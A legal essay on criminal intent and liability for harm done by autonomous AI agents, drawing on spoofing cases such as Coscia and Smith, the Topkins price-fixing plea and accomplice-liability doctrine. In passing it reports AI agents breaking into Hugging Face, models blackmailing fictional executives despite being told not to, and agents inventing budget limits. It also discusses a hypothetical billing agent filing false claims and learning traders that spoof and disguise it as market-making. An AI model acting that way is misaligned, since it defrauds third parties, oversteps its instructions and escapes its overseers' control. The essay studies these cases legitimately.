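# Criminal Intent, Corporate Knowledge and Liability for Harm Done by Autonomous AI Agents

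## What criminal law asks for, and what changes when software acts on its own

The law on criminal liability for harm done by AI agents is unsettled. An AI agent is software that receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. It may send messages, file documents, move money or log in to other computers, often with nobody checking each step. Some of those steps would be crimes if a person took them. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

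Most serious crimes require proof of a guilty mind. This is easy to find if someone tells software to steal, but harder if nobody ordered the harmful step and perhaps nobody expected it. A prosecutor then has to look for a guilty mind among the people at the developer, which built the system, and at the deployer, which put it to use. Legislatures and courts made most of the rules for doing so long before AI agents existed.

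### Act, cause and state of mind

The *actus reus* is the conduct an offence forbids, together with any circumstances or results the offence requires. *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (Lagioia and Sartor, 2019) divides it into conduct, which every offence requires, and circumstances (such as the goods belonging to someone else) and results (such as a death), which only some offences require. Failing to act usually counts as conduct only if the person had a duty to act.

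If an offence includes a result, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant's conduct caused it. The harm must be one that would not have happened without that conduct, and it must not be too remote from it. Abbott and Sarch (2019) write in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* that, for crimes such as manslaughter, harm is too remote unless it is at least of a reasonably foreseeable type. They imagine two expert programmers who separately write code for a self-driving car. The two pieces interact in a way that neither programmer could reasonably have foreseen, and the car starts driving into people in striped shirts. Both programmers contributed to the deaths, but presumably neither is guilty of a crime.

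The *mens rea* is the state of mind that an offence requires. The standard American account of it comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 for states to adopt. These provisions are the part of the Code that has influenced American law most, as *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) observes, and some legislatures took them over almost word for word: the New Hampshire General Court's *Criminal Code* is one example. There are four states of mind, here with a driver for each:

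- **Purpose**: the person's conscious object is to do the act or cause the result. A driver steers at a pedestrian in order to hit him.
- **Knowledge**: the person is aware of the relevant facts, or is practically certain of the result. A driver late for a flight ploughs through a packed crowd, wishing nobody harm but sure that someone will be hurt.
- **Recklessness**: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A driver sees children leaving a school and goes past at twice the speed limit anyway.
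- **Criminal negligence**: the person fails to notice such a risk, and the failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. A driver fiddling with the radio never sees the school at all.

Proof of a higher mental state satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. Federal criminal statutes do not follow the Code and mostly use the terms "knowingly" and "willfully". Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that acting knowingly usually means being aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal, while acting willfully also means knowing that the conduct is unlawful.

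The distinction between knowledge and recklessness matters a great deal for software. A manager who switches on a system even though she thinks it might well break the law may be reckless, but that thought alone does not amount to knowing that it will.

Act and state of mind must also coincide. A driver who hits his enemy by accident, and is delighted when he sees who it was, has not committed murder. This rule causes little trouble with most crimes, because the person who does the harm is there when it happens. But an AI agent may take the harmful step three weeks after the last human act, such as typing an instruction. The Code defines an "act" as a bodily movement, so the prosecution has to be based on the typing, or on something else that a person did or had a duty to do. The prosecutor must then prove what that person had in mind at the time of that act or omission.

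### Why the law insists on fault, and why a program cannot stand trial

Civil courts largely decide who should bear a loss, often without finding that anyone was wicked. A company must pay for damage it causes carelessly, and sometimes for damage it took every care to prevent. A criminal conviction can take away a person's liberty. Abbott and Sarch point out that it also labels the defendant a culpable offender, which a civil judgment does not, and that most theorists think it unjust to punish the innocent even when doing so would make society better off.

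American courts have given this idea some constitutional force. In a 1999 case about Jacksonville's licensing rules, a federal appeals court held that due process generally forbids imprisoning people without proof of some personal blameworthiness, and that a "responsible relation" to the wrongdoer was not enough. Criminal law does include strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty mind for at least one element of the offence, but the Code confines it to minor violations and to statutes whose drafters plainly intended it.

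At present, criminal law cannot hold the software itself responsible. The Code defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association, and a program is none of these. Similarly, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, notes in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI has no legal personality. Some American states deny AI legal personality by statute. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds Tennessee.

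In 2014 a group of artists built the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that spent up to $100 in bitcoin each week on a random purchase from an illicit online market. Its purchases, exhibited in Switzerland, included ten ecstasy pills. Swiss authorities seized the bot and the pills, but threatened to prosecute the artists rather than the bot. They dropped the case three months later, reasoning that the public interest in the questions the artwork raised justified possessing and exhibiting the drugs.

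Lagioia and Sartor give three reasons why criminal law has addressed only humans, and companies acting through humans. Only humans have had the mental states that crimes require, been able to recognise and respond to reasons well enough to be responsible, and been able to understand a legal threat and change course. They think AI systems may make all three assumptions false. Sachoulidou, in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024), disagrees, at least for now. She argues that systems without self-awareness or purposes of their own cannot exercise the judgement and free will on which blame depends, and she applies to them an old remark about corporations, that they have no soul to damn and no body to kick. The defendant in a criminal case must still be a human or a company, although some scholars propose to change that.

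### How much of the harmful act did a human write?

"Software" here covers very different things, even within hospital billing. Insurers pay hospitals according to codes that describe each treatment, so a false code can bring in money.

Software that follows fixed rules is at one end of the range. For example, a programmer might write an instruction to bill every short consultation as a long one. The Law Commission describes such systems as ones in which people supply the rules and the same input produces the same output. In the billing example, the programmer has specified the whole harmful act, and the code is close to a written plan of the fraud.

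A model that learned its policy is harder to interpret. If engineers train a model on past claims and payments and reward it for choosing billing codes that bring in more money, it may learn to overstate treatments even though nobody programmed it to. People chose the data and the target, but training produced the policy. The Law Commission gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat professional players at the board game Go. Nobody taught it its strategies, and one of its moves looked like a mistake to expert observers until later in the game.

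The human contribution to a particular act by an AI agent can be as little as one sentence stating a goal. The agent then works out which files to open, which forms to complete and what to do when something fails. These steps might not appear in the user's instruction or in anything the developer wrote.

These categories are not sharply separated. AI agents generally run on learned models, but the Random Darknet Shopper, which used no learning, bought drugs that nobody had picked. A system's sophistication is therefore a poor guide to blame. The artists chose the market and put no limits on what the bot could buy there. Lagioia and Sartor think this could have made the artists guilty of an offence that requires only recklessness or negligence.

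### The hospital's false claims

Suppose a hospital company tells an AI agent to raise billing income. The agent reads patient files, picks the codes and sends claims to insurers, including the federal government's health programmes. After some months it begins to pick codes for more expensive treatment than the patients received, and the insurers pay. Nobody told the agent to do this, and nobody at the hospital has noticed.

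Peterson and Nolette (2025) use a very similar case in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* ("scienter" means guilty knowledge). Their hospital is in financial trouble, and it also instructs the AI agent not to break the law. Such an instruction is good evidence that the managers did not want a fraud, but it does not guarantee that the agent won't commit one. The Law Commission describes a test in which an AI developer placed 16 advanced models in a simulated company, and some of them blackmailed fictional executives even when expressly told not to.

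The federal health care fraud statute carries up to ten years in prison for anyone who "knowingly and willfully" executes a scheme to defraud a health care benefit programme. The finance director who set the goal knew that the AI agent was filing claims, but not that the claims were false. The billing staff could have checked the claims and did not, but that is at most negligence, which is not enough under this statute. The developer's engineers never saw a patient file, and no court can try the AI agent itself. A company's guilt ordinarily depends on the guilt of someone who works for it, so the hospital company seems to avoid conviction too.

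The rule that act and knowledge must coincide can help the prosecutor as well as the defence. Suppose a billing manager works out in June what the billing system is doing and lets it keep running. Her knowledge does not apply to the claims filed in March, and the prosecutor's difficulty is greatest with claims like these, filed before anyone has looked. By the time the July claims are filed, she has the facts, so the argument moves to whether she did anything to further the scheme or had a duty to stop it.

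The insurers still have a remedy. Peterson and Nolette expect that a civil court could find the people involved negligent for training the AI agent badly or giving it too much freedom, and some civil statutes double or triple the damages.

### Is there a gap?

People disagree about whether cases like this reveal a gap in criminal law. In April 2023 the heads of several US agencies declared that existing legal authorities apply to AI as they do to other practices, and Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, added that there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Peterson and Nolette accept that there is no exemption but doubt that existing laws are adequate, since a statute can apply to AI in principle and still leave nobody liable.

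Lagioia and Sartor do see a gap in liability, and they show its limits by varying the shopping bot example. If the artists want the bot to buy drugs, they are guilty, however sophisticated the bot is. If they want drugs and it also buys weapons, they may be liable for the weapons too if these were a probable consequence of the plan. If they merely took an unreasonable risk, their liability depends on whether recklessness or negligence is enough for the offence. If neither intention nor recklessness can be attributed to anyone, nobody is criminally liable.

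Abbott and Sarch draw the gap even more narrowly. They think almost all crimes by AI can be traced back to people. Someone who deliberately uses software to commit a crime is much like an adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs, and the law already convicts the adult. They call the remaining cases "Hard AI Crime", which they define as harm that would be criminal if a person did it, but with no identifiable person behind it who acted culpably. Their example is a shopping program for new Harvard students that, after processing online discussions of engineering projects, buys radioactive material and has it delivered to student housing. Students die, although everyone involved took reasonable care. Abbott and Sarch knew of no high-profile case of this kind, but they were writing in 2019, when few companies used anything like today's AI agents.

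Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that legal intent has never been a description of someone's actual mental state. Courts infer it from conduct and impute it to corporations, and the law can likewise attribute an AI agent's actions to the people and companies behind it. This works well for contracts and compensation, but they call criminal law "a harder problem". They concede that there is a responsibility gap and reject filling it by attributing intent to the machine. They would prefer to prosecute people for reckless deployment or for new offences of creating unjustifiable risks, and only as a backstop to civil and regulatory penalties.

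Gervais and Nay's argument for recklessness rests partly on two experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a piece of server software while the researchers' set-up repeatedly introduced faults such as missing components, refused permissions and corrupted files. In fifty trials the agent never changed its goal, and it rarely just repeated a failed command. In the other, pairs of AI agents negotiated a hundred software licences and invented budget ceilings that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay conclude that deployers can no longer call such behaviour a freak accident. The evidence is thin, since another AI system designed and ran the experiments with minimal human steering, and building a server is very different from billing an insurer. Still, the direction of the argument seems right, because the better documented a habit of AI agents becomes, the harder it is for a deployer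 to claim it was unaware of the risk.

The two camps are closer than they look. Both would hold people to account for risks they saw and ignored, and both admit that this leaves some cases uncovered. Sachoulidou also weighs new endangerment offences and favours regulation. She argues that when the causal link between a person's conduct and the harm cannot be established, it is better to admit a gap in liability than to convict whoever was nearest.

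The hospital case suggests that "the gap" is two problems. In some cases, such as the Harvard story, nobody is to blame, and these should become rarer as people learn what AI agents tend to do. In others, somebody is to blame, but not to the degree that the statute requires. A finance director who had read every study of AI agents, saw a real danger of false claims and went ahead anyway would be reckless. But she would still not have known that the claims were false, so a "knowingly" offence would, on its face, not cover her either.

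## Proving intent from a program's design: spoofing and other trading cases

Criminal intent is easier to prove when someone wrote the harmful conduct into the software, because the program then shows what its owner wanted. The best-known prosecutions of this kind concern spoofing, which means placing a bid or offer while intending to cancel it before another trader accepts it. Such a case depends almost entirely on what the trader intended when placing the order.

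### How a spoof works

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a commodity on a future date at a price fixed now. On an exchange, buyers enter bids and sellers enter offers, and the order book lists those that nobody has accepted yet. Here is an invented order book for corn, with prices per bushel:

| Order | Price | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | $3.07 | 20 |
| Offer to sell | $3.06 | 15 |
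| Bid to buy | $3.04 | 12 |
| Bid to buy | $3.03 | 18 |

Nothing trades for the moment, because the cheapest seller wants $3.06 and the keenest buyer will pay only $3.04. Suppose a trader would like five contracts at $3.02. He could enter a bid at that price and hope. If he spoofs, he takes four steps:

1. He enters a bid for five contracts at $3.02. He wants this order to trade.
2. He offers 60 contracts at $3.07, another 60 at $3.06 and another 60 at $3.05. He does not want to sell any of them.
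3. Other traders, many of them using programs, now face 215 contracts for sale and bids for only 35. They expect the price to fall, so the other buyers withdraw their bids and a nervous seller accepts his at $3.02.
4. He cancels his offers of 180 contracts.

He can then do the same in reverse, offering his five contracts at $3.05 and entering large bids just below. A corn contract covers 5,000 bushels, so a gain of three cents a bushel on five contracts is $750. The risk is that somebody accepts his large sell orders before he cancels them, in which case he has sold 180 contracts that he never wanted to sell. Anyone who automates a spoof therefore has to program a way to cancel the large orders quickly, and that leaves evidence in the code.

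### What the statute requires

Cancelling an order is lawful, and fast traders do it constantly, so when Congress banned spoofing in 2010, it defined the offence by intent. The provision, 7 U.S.C. 6c(a)(5)(C), covers trading that is "of the character of" or "commonly known to the trade as" spoofing. It defines spoofing in brackets as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". Another section makes a knowing violation a crime.

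Recklessness does not satisfy this definition. The same subsection bans two other practices, and neither ban requires intent. One covers "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading in the closing period, when the exchange sets the settlement price. The other covers violating bids and offers, for example by paying more than the lowest price available, and mentions no mental state. The spoofing paragraph requires "intent", and a court would have trouble reading "reckless" into it when Congress used that word in the paragraph just before. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, read the spoofing ban the same way in guidance it proposed in 2011. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) recounts that, under this proposal, reckless trading was not spoofing, and neither was the good-faith cancellation of a partly filled order.

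A high-frequency trader who enters a thousand orders is practically certain to cancel most of them as prices move, but is willing to let any of them trade. If awareness of a likely cancellation were enough to prove spoofing, ordinary market-making would be a crime.

As the CFTC reads the spoofing rule, a trader breaks it by placing even one order that he already intends to cancel. Industry groups asked the CFTC to also require an intent to manipulate the market, but it declined. Prosecutors still tend to prove what the false order was for, since few people would believe that a trader risked millions of dollars on orders for no reason.

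### The decoy programs

The leading case is *United States v. Coscia* (2017), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and ran them for about ten weeks from August 2011.

The opinion describes one round of copper trading. Coscia offered to sell five contracts at 32755, in the exchange's price units, which was above the market price. He then placed large bids at 32740, 32745 and 32750, the price rose, and the five contracts sold. Next he bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed offers totalling 184 contracts at 32770 and 32765. The price dropped, he bought his five, and the large offers disappeared. The round took about two thirds of a second and gained him one tick, the smallest possible price step, on each of the five contracts. Over the ten weeks, the programs repeated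 the pattern tens of thousands of times and placed more than 450,000 large orders, and Coscia made $1.4 million.

The programs' designer, Jeremiah Park, was a witness at the trial, unlike Jitesh Thakkar, whom prosecutors later charged over software he wrote for another spoofer, Navinder Sarao. Park testified that Coscia wanted the programs to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. He took this to mean getting a reaction from other traders' algorithms. He also explained that the large orders were meant to avoid being filled, and that the programs cancelled them in any of three circumstances:

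- a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds;
- another trader had filled part of the large orders;
- the small order had been completely filled.

Witnesses then compared Coscia's trading with other people's. The order-to-trade ratio in the table is a trader's average order size divided by the average size of the resulting trades, so Coscia's average order was about sixteen times as large as his average trade.

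| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | about 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Order-to-trade ratio | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |
| Share of all cancellations in Brent oil futures, Intercontinental Exchange | 96% | 4% for everyone else |

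Prosecutors charged only Coscia's Chicago trading, but the jury heard about both exchanges. The Intercontinental Exchange's compliance director found it especially odd that Coscia used orders of two sizes with completely different cancellation rates. Traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate.

Coscia argued that his orders were real. Anyone could have accepted them, and traders did so thousands of times. He said he had noticed that trading picked up when one side of the market was larger than the other, and had built a program around that. He had more difficulty explaining why only the large orders had cancellation conditions. When CFTC lawyers asked him, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that cancelling the large orders reduced his risk, which he thought was common sense.

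The jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015. The judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison followed by two years of supervised release, and used his $1.4 million gain to estimate the losses because nobody could total them across thousands of anonymous trades.

On appeal Coscia argued that the statute was unconstitutionally vague. He said that no CFTC rule, settled industry usage or legislative history explained what "spoofing" meant, and that the statute gave prosecutors no measurable way to tell him apart from other high-frequency traders, who cancel 98% of their orders. The Seventh Circuit held that the words in brackets define the term, so traders need no other guidance. Because the statute clearly covered Coscia's own conduct, he could not challenge it on behalf of a hypothetical honest trader, and in any case the intent requirement limits whom prosecutors can charge.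 The court distinguished spoofs from lawful conditional orders, such as a "fill-or-kill" order, which lapses unless it trades in full at once. Traders who place conditional orders hope they will trade, while spoofers hope theirs won't.

### From instruction to intent

The proof against Coscia starts with his request for a decoy. The cancellation conditions show that Park built this request into the programs. The trading record shows that the programs did in the market what Park had designed them to do, which rules out a bug. It also shows that other traders' orders behaved quite differently, which makes an innocent explanation hard to believe. The jury could infer from these facts that Coscia intended, when he placed the large orders, to cancel them. The court stressed that no single piece of such evidence has to be decisive.

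The last inference links Coscia's intent to orders placed later. He cannot have thought about each of 450,000 orders, nearly all of which lasted less than a second, so any intent he had must have been formed by the time he commissioned the programs and switched them on. The court nonetheless treated him as having placed every order himself, with that intent. This is reasonable because his plan already settled what would happen to each large order, and the programs determined only the timing. The plan also explains how the prosecution met the rule that act and state of mind must coincide, although Coscia acted first and the programs placed the orders automatically afterward.

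The conviction would probably have stood without Park's testimony about decoys. The court wrote that the cancellation conditions, read together, "clearly indicate an intent to cancel", and it treated the trading record as further support. The program cancelled a large order if it went unfilled for a certain time, if part of it was filled, or if the small order was filled, since the large order had then served its purpose. A prosecutor who has code this readable may not need a witness to explain what it was for.

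Defendants have since attacked the weakest point in this reasoning, which is that the intent to cancel was conditional. Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, two JPMorgan traders whose appeal the same court decided in August 2025, argued that spoofing requires an unconditional intent to cancel, and that the evidence showed at most that they meant to cancel if their order on the other side was filled. The court upheld their convictions. The argument matters for software because practically every cancellation rule in a program is conditional. A sensible test is whether the design leaves any realistic situation in which the owner would want the large order to trade, which Coscia's conditions did not.

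### Spoofing as fraud

Smith and Nowak entered their orders by hand, so there was no code to read. According to the Department of Justice's *Former J.P. Morgan Traders Convicted of Fraud, Attempted Price Manipulation, and Spoofing*, their scheme ran for more than eight years and involved thousands of trading sequences. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Gregg Smith* (2025) reports fill rates much like Coscia's. In a set of 100 trading episodes, other traders filled 0.18% of Smith's spoof orders and 79.11% of his genuine ones. For Nowak, the figures were 0.22% and 90.11%.

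The rest of the evidence came from former colleagues. One testified that Smith and Nowak had taught him to spoof and that Smith complained when somebody accepted a spoof order. Another had seen Smith throw his glasses at the screen for the same reason. After compliance officials warned the traders to stop, Smith said, "There goes the business." Despite this evidence, the jury deadlocked after a week, but it later convicted both men on every charge except conspiracy.

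The defendants also argued on appeal that they had not committed fraud, because their counterparties got exactly the contracts they had agreed to buy or sell, at the agreed price, and a false impression of supply and demand is no worse than bluffing in a negotiation. The Supreme Court had just rejected a similar argument in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), which holds that tricking somebody into a deal with a material lie can be fraud even if the victim loses nothing. The Seventh Circuit added that spoofing would be fraud even without that ruling. Traders on the Chicago exchanges assume that every order is genuine, so placing an order with a private intent to cancel it is an implied lie.

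The law firm Quinn Emanuel, writing from the defence side, finds this too simple. It argues that the trader would have had to honour a spoof order if anyone had accepted it, so it is not obvious what was false. Coscia had made the same argument, and the court answered that he was confusing "illusory orders with an illusion of market movement". That answer is convincing for Coscia, whose programs were designed to create that illusion. But it also means that the lie, like the intent to cancel, depends on somebody's private plan, and that placing a large order and later cancelling it is not a lie without one.

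A third JPMorgan trader, Christopher Jordan, admitted spoofing but told an FBI agent that he did not think it was wrong. The judge instructed the jury that Jordan acted "knowingly" if he was aware of the nature of his conduct, even if he did not know that it broke federal law. The jury convicted him. A trader who understands what a program does therefore gains little by saying that he thought it was allowed.

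### A price-fixing agreement and a fight between bots

David Topkins sold posters through Amazon's marketplace. In *United States v. Topkins* (2015), he agreed to plead guilty to conspiring with other sellers to fix the prices of certain posters between September 2013 and January 2014, and to pay a $20,000 fine. The sellers had agreed to coordinate their prices using particular pricing algorithms, and Topkins wrote code instructing his company's software to follow the agreement.

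Criminal intent was easier to identify here than in Coscia's case, because price-fixing consists of agreeing with a competitor, and the sellers had agreed before any algorithm set a price. The code carried out the agreement and helped to prove it. But the case does not help prosecutors against sellers who never communicate and whose pricing systems separately learn that high prices are profitable. Without an agreement there is no conspiracy, even if the prices resemble a cartel's.

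The prosecution of the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno shows that a detailed human plan may not be enough either. According to Steptoe's *From MIT to Federal Trial*, a law firm's account from before the trial, prosecutors accused them of wire fraud and conspiracy over a $25 million exploit in April 2023 on Ethereum, a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. Transactions enter the ledger in blocks, and their order within a block can decide who makes money. Some traders run bots that detect a pending purchase, buy just before it and sell just after it at a higher price. LexisNexis reports that the prosecutor called the exploit a "high-speed bait-and-switch" in his opening statement. Prosecutors alleged that the brothers plotted for months to lure such bots into a trap, using a flaw in MEV-boost, software that most of the network's transaction-checkers rely on.

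The trial lasted four weeks. According to Blockworks, the jurors had to decide who, if anyone, had been defrauded, rather than what had happened. The alleged victims ran bots that lost money to the brothers' bots. BeInCrypto reports that the prosecution relied on the brothers' "wrongful purpose" and that the judge, like the one in Jordan's case, saw no requirement that the brothers knew their actions were illegal. The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. ForkLog's *US Court Dismisses Case Against MEV Bot Attackers* quotes a note in which the jurors were "unanimously convinced that we are making no progress", but its headline is misleading, because a mistrial neither convicts nor acquits. Within days, prosecutors asked for a second trial.

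Blockworks' commentator, who had read the transcript, thought a mistrial was the right outcome. A hung jury sets no precedent, but the case contrasts with Coscia's. His orders also fooled algorithms, and the court readily called that deceit. One difference may be that a futures exchange's rules require every order to be genuine, so the owner of a program that relies on those orders is entitled to expect that they are. It is much less clear what a bot's owner is entitled to expect from strangers on Ethereum. Evidence of a program's design can show what the defendants meant to do, but not necessarily that it was fraud.

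### Trading systems that learn to manipulate

Coscia, Topkins and the Peraire-Buenos all had a plan before their software ran. A system that learns by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting towards those that earn a higher reward, may not need one. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on governing AI in finance, reviews two experiments in simulated markets. In one, researchers gave a learning trader the sole task of maximising profit, and it discovered spoofing as long as it could place and cancel orders. In the other, a model learned to spoof and to disguise its spoofing as ordinary market-making.

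*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas, 2024) models a market maker, a trader who continually quotes prices for both buying and selling. Such a trader risks being left with a stock of contracts when the price moves. The learning algorithm settled on spoofing strategies more often when the market maker was willing to bear more of this risk. Setting a risk tolerance is an ordinary business choice, and nobody would read it as an instruction to deceive.

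A more recent experiment, *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026), tested whether a learning trader would discover manipulation in a simulated market that allowed it. An order of size *v* moved the price permanently by an amount proportional to *v*^0.1, so an order ten times as large moved it only about 1.26 times as far. The trader also paid a cost that rose with *v*². Many small purchases were therefore a cheap way to push the price up, and the trader could then sell everything at the higher price.

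The learning trader's only inputs were the time, its own holding and the current price. Each episode had 21 steps, and it had to end each one owning nothing. Early in training it mixed purchases with sales. By the end of 500 episodes it was buying for 20 steps and selling everything at the last, which is a simple "pump and dump". The researchers then ran the finished strategy 1,000 times at each of three levels of volatility, the size of the market's random price swings:

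| Volatility per step | Average profit per run | Chance of a result this strong from luck alone (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (low) | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 0.003 (medium) | 0.0005 | 0.010 |
| 0.0168 (high) | 0.0011 | 0.400 |

At low and medium volatility the profits were small but reliable. At medium volatility the trader beat a conventional program that had the correct formula for the market but had to estimate the formula's parameters from data. The high-volatility setting was the realistic one, based on Microsoft's share price in April 2018, and there the profit was indistinguishable from luck. The result shows that a learning system can find manipulation in a market where manipulation is easy enough, but not that real markets are like this.

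The discovery may also not have been entirely unprompted, because part of the pattern came from the set-up. The reward formula favoured trading in one direction at every step, and the rules forced the trader to reverse its position at the end. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that the preference for buying came from the formula. When they changed a sign in it, the trader sold first and bought back last. They also point out that the researchers in a 2016 study had supplied spoofing as a ready-made action, and the system learned only when to use it. A firm that supplied spoofing in this way would be in much the same position as Coscia.

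Their trader had no order book and cancelled nothing, so its conduct would not count as spoofing. A prosecutor would have to charge price manipulation, which has its own intent requirements. But suppose a firm trains a similar system on a real order book, and it ends up trading exactly as Coscia's programs did, with the same fill rates. The firm told it to make money within its risk limits and never asked for a decoy. The cancellation conditions, if that is still the right term, are spread across thousands of numerical weights that no engineer chose one by one. The prosecutor would have only the trading record, which is weaker evidence if the system has learned to make its orders look like market-making.

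In Coscia's case the record confirmed a plan that other evidence had already revealed. By itself, such a record shows that the system places large orders and cancels them when a small one trades. This may be enough to say what the orders are for, and some formal definitions of machine intent proposed by computer scientists might even count that purpose as the system's own intent. But the statute applies to a "person" who bids or offers with intent to cancel, and the record alone does not show that anyone at the firm had that intent.

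### What could replace the instruction

Prosecutors would have to look for the plan in the records of how people built, tested and supervised the system. The obvious place to start is the reward, the nearest thing to an instruction that a learning system gets. In the pump-and-dump experiment, the reward explained much of the behaviour. If engineers had added a bonus for moving the price just before the system's own small orders traded, a jury could read that much as Coscia's jury read his request to Park. Most rewards will be less revealing. "Maximise profit" describes the aim of nearly every trading firm, and Cartea and colleagues' risk setting leads to spoofing only indirectly, in a way that the person who chose it may never have considered. The reward proves intent only if its designer understood what behaviour it would produce, and a prosecutor would need emails, design notes or earlier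 experiments to show that.

Test results may be better evidence. A careful firm runs a new system in simulation before letting it trade. If the report shows that 0.1% of the system's large orders are filled, compared with a third of its small ones, and the head of trading reads it and approves the launch, she knows what the system does. Cartea and colleagues offer conditions for predicting whether an algorithm will learn to spoof, which they describe as simple to apply, so a firm could check for this before training begins. Engineers could also test what the large orders are for. They could run the system with no small order on the other side to see if it still places the large ones, or make it leave every order open for a full second and measure how much its profit falls.

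It is harder to say whether such knowledge amounts to "intent to cancel". The Seventh Circuit required a specific intent at the time the order is placed. A defence lawyer would say that the head of trading merely foresaw the cancellations, as every market maker does. The answer depends on the source of the profit. If the second test shows that most of the profit depends on cancelling the large orders, and she runs the system for that profit, then cancelling them is her means of making it, and people normally intend the means they choose. If the spoofs contribute little and she would happily do without them, she has knowledge but probably not intent. She can intend the cancellations without having given any instruction, but the prosecution has to prove both the source of the profit and that she knew it.

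The case against a firm would be stronger if it kept using the system after a warning. The Chicago exchange began to investigate Smith after another market participant complained, and a firm running a learned system might receive a similar complaint. Its response would be evidence of its intent. Smith's anger when somebody accepted his spoof orders was good evidence that he had never wanted them to trade. The equivalent might be an engineer who logs each filled large order as a fault and retrains the system to cancel faster. A firm that instead suspends the system and penalises the pattern in training gives a jury good reason to think it never wanted the system to trade that way.

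A complaint helps to prove intent only for orders the system places after the complaint arrives, because, as with the hospital's false claims, what managers learn later does not count for earlier acts. For the earlier orders, a prosecutor would need an offence that requires a lower mental state, such as the ban on reckless disregard for orderly trading, which applies only to the closing period.

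## When the maker of a tool answers for the crime of its user

Michael Coscia planned the spoofing, and Jeremiah Park wrote the programs that did it. Prosecutors used Park as a witness, but the law also allows them to charge the maker of a tool alongside its user, through accomplice liability (intentionally helping or encouraging another person's crime) or conspiracy (agreeing to commit a crime). Knowing that the tool might be misused is usually not enough to make its maker guilty under either.

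### Helping and agreeing

Under the federal accomplice statute, 18 U.S.C. 2, a person who aids or abets an offence is punishable as if he had committed it himself. The prosecutor must prove three things:

1. Somebody committed the offence.
2. The defendant did something to further it.
3. The defendant did this intending the offence to succeed.

Even slight help can make someone an accomplice, so most disputes are about intent. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a person who actively joins in a crime, knowing its full extent in advance, intends it. In a footnote, the Court left open the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". Most software companies are closer to the shop owner than to someone who actively joins in the crime.

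Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people to commit a crime, though the crime need not happen. The defendant must have joined the agreement knowingly and, as Just Security puts it, with the specific intent that the crime be carried out. A sale is also an agreement, but normally only to exchange goods for money. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to treat people who supplied sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers as conspirators merely because they knew what the goods were for.

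Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, the Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a company that sold morphine by mail to a small-town doctor. He was buying 5,000 to 6,000 tablets a month, while an ordinary doctor needed about 400 half-strength tablets a year. The company had encouraged bulk orders with discounts. Because morphine was a restricted drug, a huge order of it was much more suspicious than a huge order of sugar. The jury could infer that the company had gone beyond tolerating the doctor's crime and had made it part of its own business.

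Some states have a lesser offence for people who know they are helping with a crime but do not care whether it happens. New York's criminal facilitation statute applies when someone believes he is probably helping a person who intends to commit a crime, and that person uses the help to commit it. But the statute still requires a belief about a particular person, which a company with millions of customers seldom has.

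### Suppliers at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has decided several recent cases about companies whose products or services other people misused. The companies won all of them, though not always for reasons that matter to a criminal court.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They argued that the companies had aided and abetted the attack by hosting the group's posts and recommending them to users. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and the companies had given the Islamic State only the services they gave everybody, including recommendation algorithms that matched any content with any user likely to look at it. The Court did accept that more direct and substantial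 help can make up for weaker proof of knowledge.

*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) is a better guide to criminal law than *Taamneh*, which arose under an anti-terrorism statute, though both were civil cases. Federal law shields gun makers from most lawsuits unless they knowingly broke a gun law, so the Court had to decide whether Mexico had described a violation of the criminal accomplice statute. Mexico alleged that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, imposed no controls on them, and designed some guns to appeal to drug cartels. The Court unanimously found this insufficient. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted, and a maker that treats bad dealers like all the others is at most indifferent to what they do. The designs that allegedly attracted cartels also appealed to lawful buyers.

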